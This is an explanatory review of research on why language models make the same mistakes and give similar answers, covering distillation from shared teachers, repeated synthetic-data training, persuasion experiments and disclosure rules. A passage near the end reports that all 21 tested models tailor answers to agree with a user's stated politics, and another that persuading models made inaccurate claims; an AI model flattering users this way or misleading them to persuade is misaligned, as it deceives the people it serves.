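A majority vote would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the models' errors were independent, but it cuts the rate only to 6.5% when the models share a teacher.

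Models can fail together without a shared teacher because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose three models each get 40% of the hardest fifth of the questions wrong and 2.5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. If their errors are otherwise independent, all three will be wrong on about 1.3% of the questions, 13 times the 0.1% expected if every question were equally hard. Giving the same wrong answer is therefore better evidence of a common source than failing on the same question.

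### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

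Random picking is an easy standard to beat, since a tempting wrong option will attract models that have nothing to do with each other. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one for 38 models on ten benchmarks. They looked at cases where at least one of two models was wrong, and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer ($A$). They then estimated the rate to expect ($E$) from the pair's error rates and from how often the other models' wrong answers to each question matched. The corrected score is

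$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}.$$

The score averaged about 0.14, where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means the maximum. So the models share some errors even after accounting for tempting wrong answers.

This correction may hide part of a shared teacher's effect. If most of the 38 models had copied the same mistake, it would look like a tempting option, and $E$ would rise along with $A$. The score therefore detects unusually similar pairs better than it detects an error that nearly every model inherited.

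Newer tests suggest that voting helps little in some specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models gave the right answer to 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote did not always select that answer.

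Different models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so differences in the questions could explain part of the gap.

Shared judgements matter most when people can't appeal to a different model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Random ranking ignores the quality of applicants, so part of the difference may be due to poor candidates rather than shared error.

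### How alike the answers to open questions are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known evidence on open-ended questions, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests with many possible answers and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Among the 25 models in the main comparison, two models' answers were on average 71–82% similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

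*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that such figures are hard to interpret. Pairs of answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72 even when their ideas were completely different, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the threshold of 0.8 that the earlier study had used. Pairs in the earlier study passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. But without people's answers to the same requests, nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than people.

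In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the measurement problem by asking for one word and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, while 31% of people in an older American survey named it first. Across the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The people were mostly US students from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. The results are good evidence that models vary less than people, at least in their choice of words like these.

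It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models from different companies were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, their answers grew more similar over time, with the average distance between them falling from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

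In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed trend across 25 measures. Between 2024 and 2026, the models became more alike in overall meaning but less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, including wording and some of the finer content. Both studies can be right, because Patel and colleagues measured only overall meaning.

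### How much of this comes from distillation

A shared teacher can make students' errors more alike. The clearest evidence comes from a particle physics paper, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), which trained small classifiers with and without a teacher. In all 30 pairs, the student with a teacher repeated more of that teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without one. These classifiers learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so the result may not apply to language models trained on written answers.

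*ErrOPD* (2026) tested language models with a planted error, a list that breaks off after the seventh item. One teacher made this error in 2.25% of its answers. Students trained with forward KL, the objective also used in training on written answers, made it in about 1.5%. Students trained with reverse KL never made it in 6,400 answers. Models that share a teacher may share many of its errors or hardly any, depending on the training method.

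Two models can also agree because their base models already did. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five subjects they tested. The model still strongly favoured one image for most of the subjects. That preference probably came from pretraining, while the metaphors taught the model a format.

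Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per subject, written with Claude's help, to the fine-tuning data. When the metaphor used an image the model already tended to produce, that image appeared in 48–92% of the new answers. When it compared time to a sandwich or hope to ice cream, the model did not use it. The model learned an implausible image for time only after the data included five to seven copies. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify common answers but not introduce them. Their own result with repeated copies shows that this is too strong. A teacher model that repeats a phrase across thousands of answers supplies far more than seven copies of it.

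Parikh's results are consistent with both pretraining and fine-tuning contributing to the similarity between models' answers. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 54%. Part of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities of only the most popular answers, the base model already ranked the most common one first in 68% of the categories, and fine-tuning didn't change that share.

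The tendency to pick the word "serendipity" does seem to have come from fine-tuning. When told to pick any word, the base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned model produced it in 27 of 198. In the fine-tuning data, an invented random-word tool also returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This suggests that model-written data was the source, but nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

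An attempt to measure distillation directly is less convincing. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports high levels in most models except Claude, Doubao and Gemini. It infers this from similarities between models' answers and from whether a model misidentifies itself under manipulation, both of which can have other causes. It also found higher levels in base models than in finished assistants. If training on a teacher's answers were the main cause, the assistants should normally have scored higher.

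Pretraining seems to explain much of the similarity between models' ordinary answers. Distillation probably adds to it, but how much is unknown. To measure this, researchers could train several different base models on one teacher's answers, train copies of the same base models on answers from different teachers, and compare how often the models in each group give the same wrong answer.

### When students become teachers

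Developers also train new models on the answers of distilled models. If each generation repeated two thirds of its teacher's errors, as in the *ErrOPD* experiment, about 30% of the original errors would remain after three generations, along with new errors from each teacher. A preference can instead grow stronger with each generation, because the selection of answers can reinforce it.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested repeated training on political news. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources. The model then wrote continuations of the articles, and they trained the next version on those. They repeated this for ten rounds and used a separate classifier to label the political leaning of each text.

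Before any of this training, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's texts as right-leaning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human-written articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of training on synthetic text. By the tenth round, the text was largely incoherent.

Keeping 10% of the real articles in every round prevented the collapse, and so did keeping all the earlier training data. Both remedies also stopped the rightward drift, with right-leaning texts at about 42% after ten rounds. The study found drift with preserved quality only in a separate experiment that started with centrist articles. Keeping some real articles protected quality there, but the share of centrist texts still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

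The experiment is weak evidence about current practice for other reasons too. GPT-2 trained on its own text, so it could not pick up another model's outlook. It always wrote the most probable continuation, and training on such text can make a model more one-sided even if it has no political preference. Developers today usually start with a far more capable model, use a different model as the teacher and filter the answers. The direction of the drift is also weak evidence about modern assistants, most of which lean left in tests.

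Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to current practice. They trained Llama over repeated rounds, which made its gender bias worse, but it too was trained on its own text. DeepSeek's models offer limited evidence from real products. DeepSeek trained its V3-0324 chat model on reasoning from R1, and in Parikh's test that version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. The later V3.2's training history also includes model-written reasoning, but it did so in only 7 categories and was among the most varied of the 105 models, so repeated distillation doesn't have to make answers uniform.

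### Whether a slanted model changes people's views

The social harm from a shared leaning depends on whether users adopt it. Soares and colleagues summarise experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which people talked with a model that argued for a candidate. The conversations changed voting intentions more than traditional campaign advertisements do. In some conditions, the models made more inaccurate claims but were still persuasive.

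Those models were told to persuade, while a student with an inherited leaning usually just answers questions. A 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues is closer to that situation. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model while forming opinions on little-known political issues and dividing up a city's budget. People who talked with a liberal or conservative model tended to shift their opinions and budgets towards its side, even when that side was opposed to their own party.

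This is the more relevant evidence, but the researchers had instructed the models to be strongly partisan. A typical inherited leaning is much milder, and people have few existing views to defend on little-known issues. The experiment also can't show whether the change lasts for months or adds up when several models lean the same way.

Soares and colleagues found that all 21 models they tested also adjust their answers to the user. For a user who states their politics, a shared tendency to agree may matter more than a shared political leaning, because every model would confirm what that user already thinks.

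### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, has a section on synthetic data and mentions distillation. A provider that made or commissioned synthetic data has to name the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market, and give some information about any others.

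That covers the teacher of a major new model, but it leaves two large gaps. First, under Commission guidelines from the same month, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand answers uses far less, so it generally wouldn't make the company a provider. Second, the question is about data the provider made or commissioned, so it could miss a teacher whose answers came from a public collection of conversations.

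In the United States, a July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A leaning that a student model picked up by accident may not break this rule. In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documents such as a model or data card. These could name the teacher model, but a vendor could probably leave it out.

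### The dispute over naming the teacher

The main argument for naming a model's teacher is practical. A hospital that wants three models to check one another could avoid choosing three with the same teacher. A buyer could test a model on subjects where its teacher is known to be censored or wrong. If someone found a serious error in a teacher, the developers of its students would know to look for it in their own models.

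Recording which model wrote each answer costs almost nothing if developers do it as they collect the answers, though they object to the expense. Identifying the models later can be impossible, especially for public datasets that mix many models' answers. Developers also cannot list every model whose text was already on the web.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the choice of teachers and prompts is part of what a company sells. But the choice of teacher may not stay secret. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, identified teachers from grammatical patterns in a student's text. They tested 12 public models descended from two students of DeepSeek R1. Other groups had trained most of the 12 further, without using any more of R1's answers. The method picked R1 for all 12, with either mathematics or conversation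 prompts.

All 12 models had the same teacher, and the method can identify a teacher only if it is among the candidates tested. Closely related models may also be too similar to tell apart. Finding no match doesn't prove that the student had no teacher. The method is useful for checking a developer's statement about the teacher, but it can't replace that statement.

Legal risk is probably the hardest objection to answer. If a teacher's terms forbid training competing models, a developer who names that teacher may be publishing evidence against itself. Developers who broke such terms therefore have the strongest reason not to name the teacher. Confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor would reduce that risk, but the hospital choosing its three models wouldn't see the information.

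Buyers can test models on questions from their own field and count the wrong answers they share, without waiting for this dispute to end. How different the models' answers sound is not a reliable guide, because Tieman and Markou found that models whose open-ended answers differed more in meaning were no less likely to make the same mistakes.

If developers do disclose a teacher, naming it isn't enough, because what a student inherits can depend heavily on the prompts the teacher answered. Ai2's account of Olmo 3 Think is more useful because it also gives each teacher's prompts.
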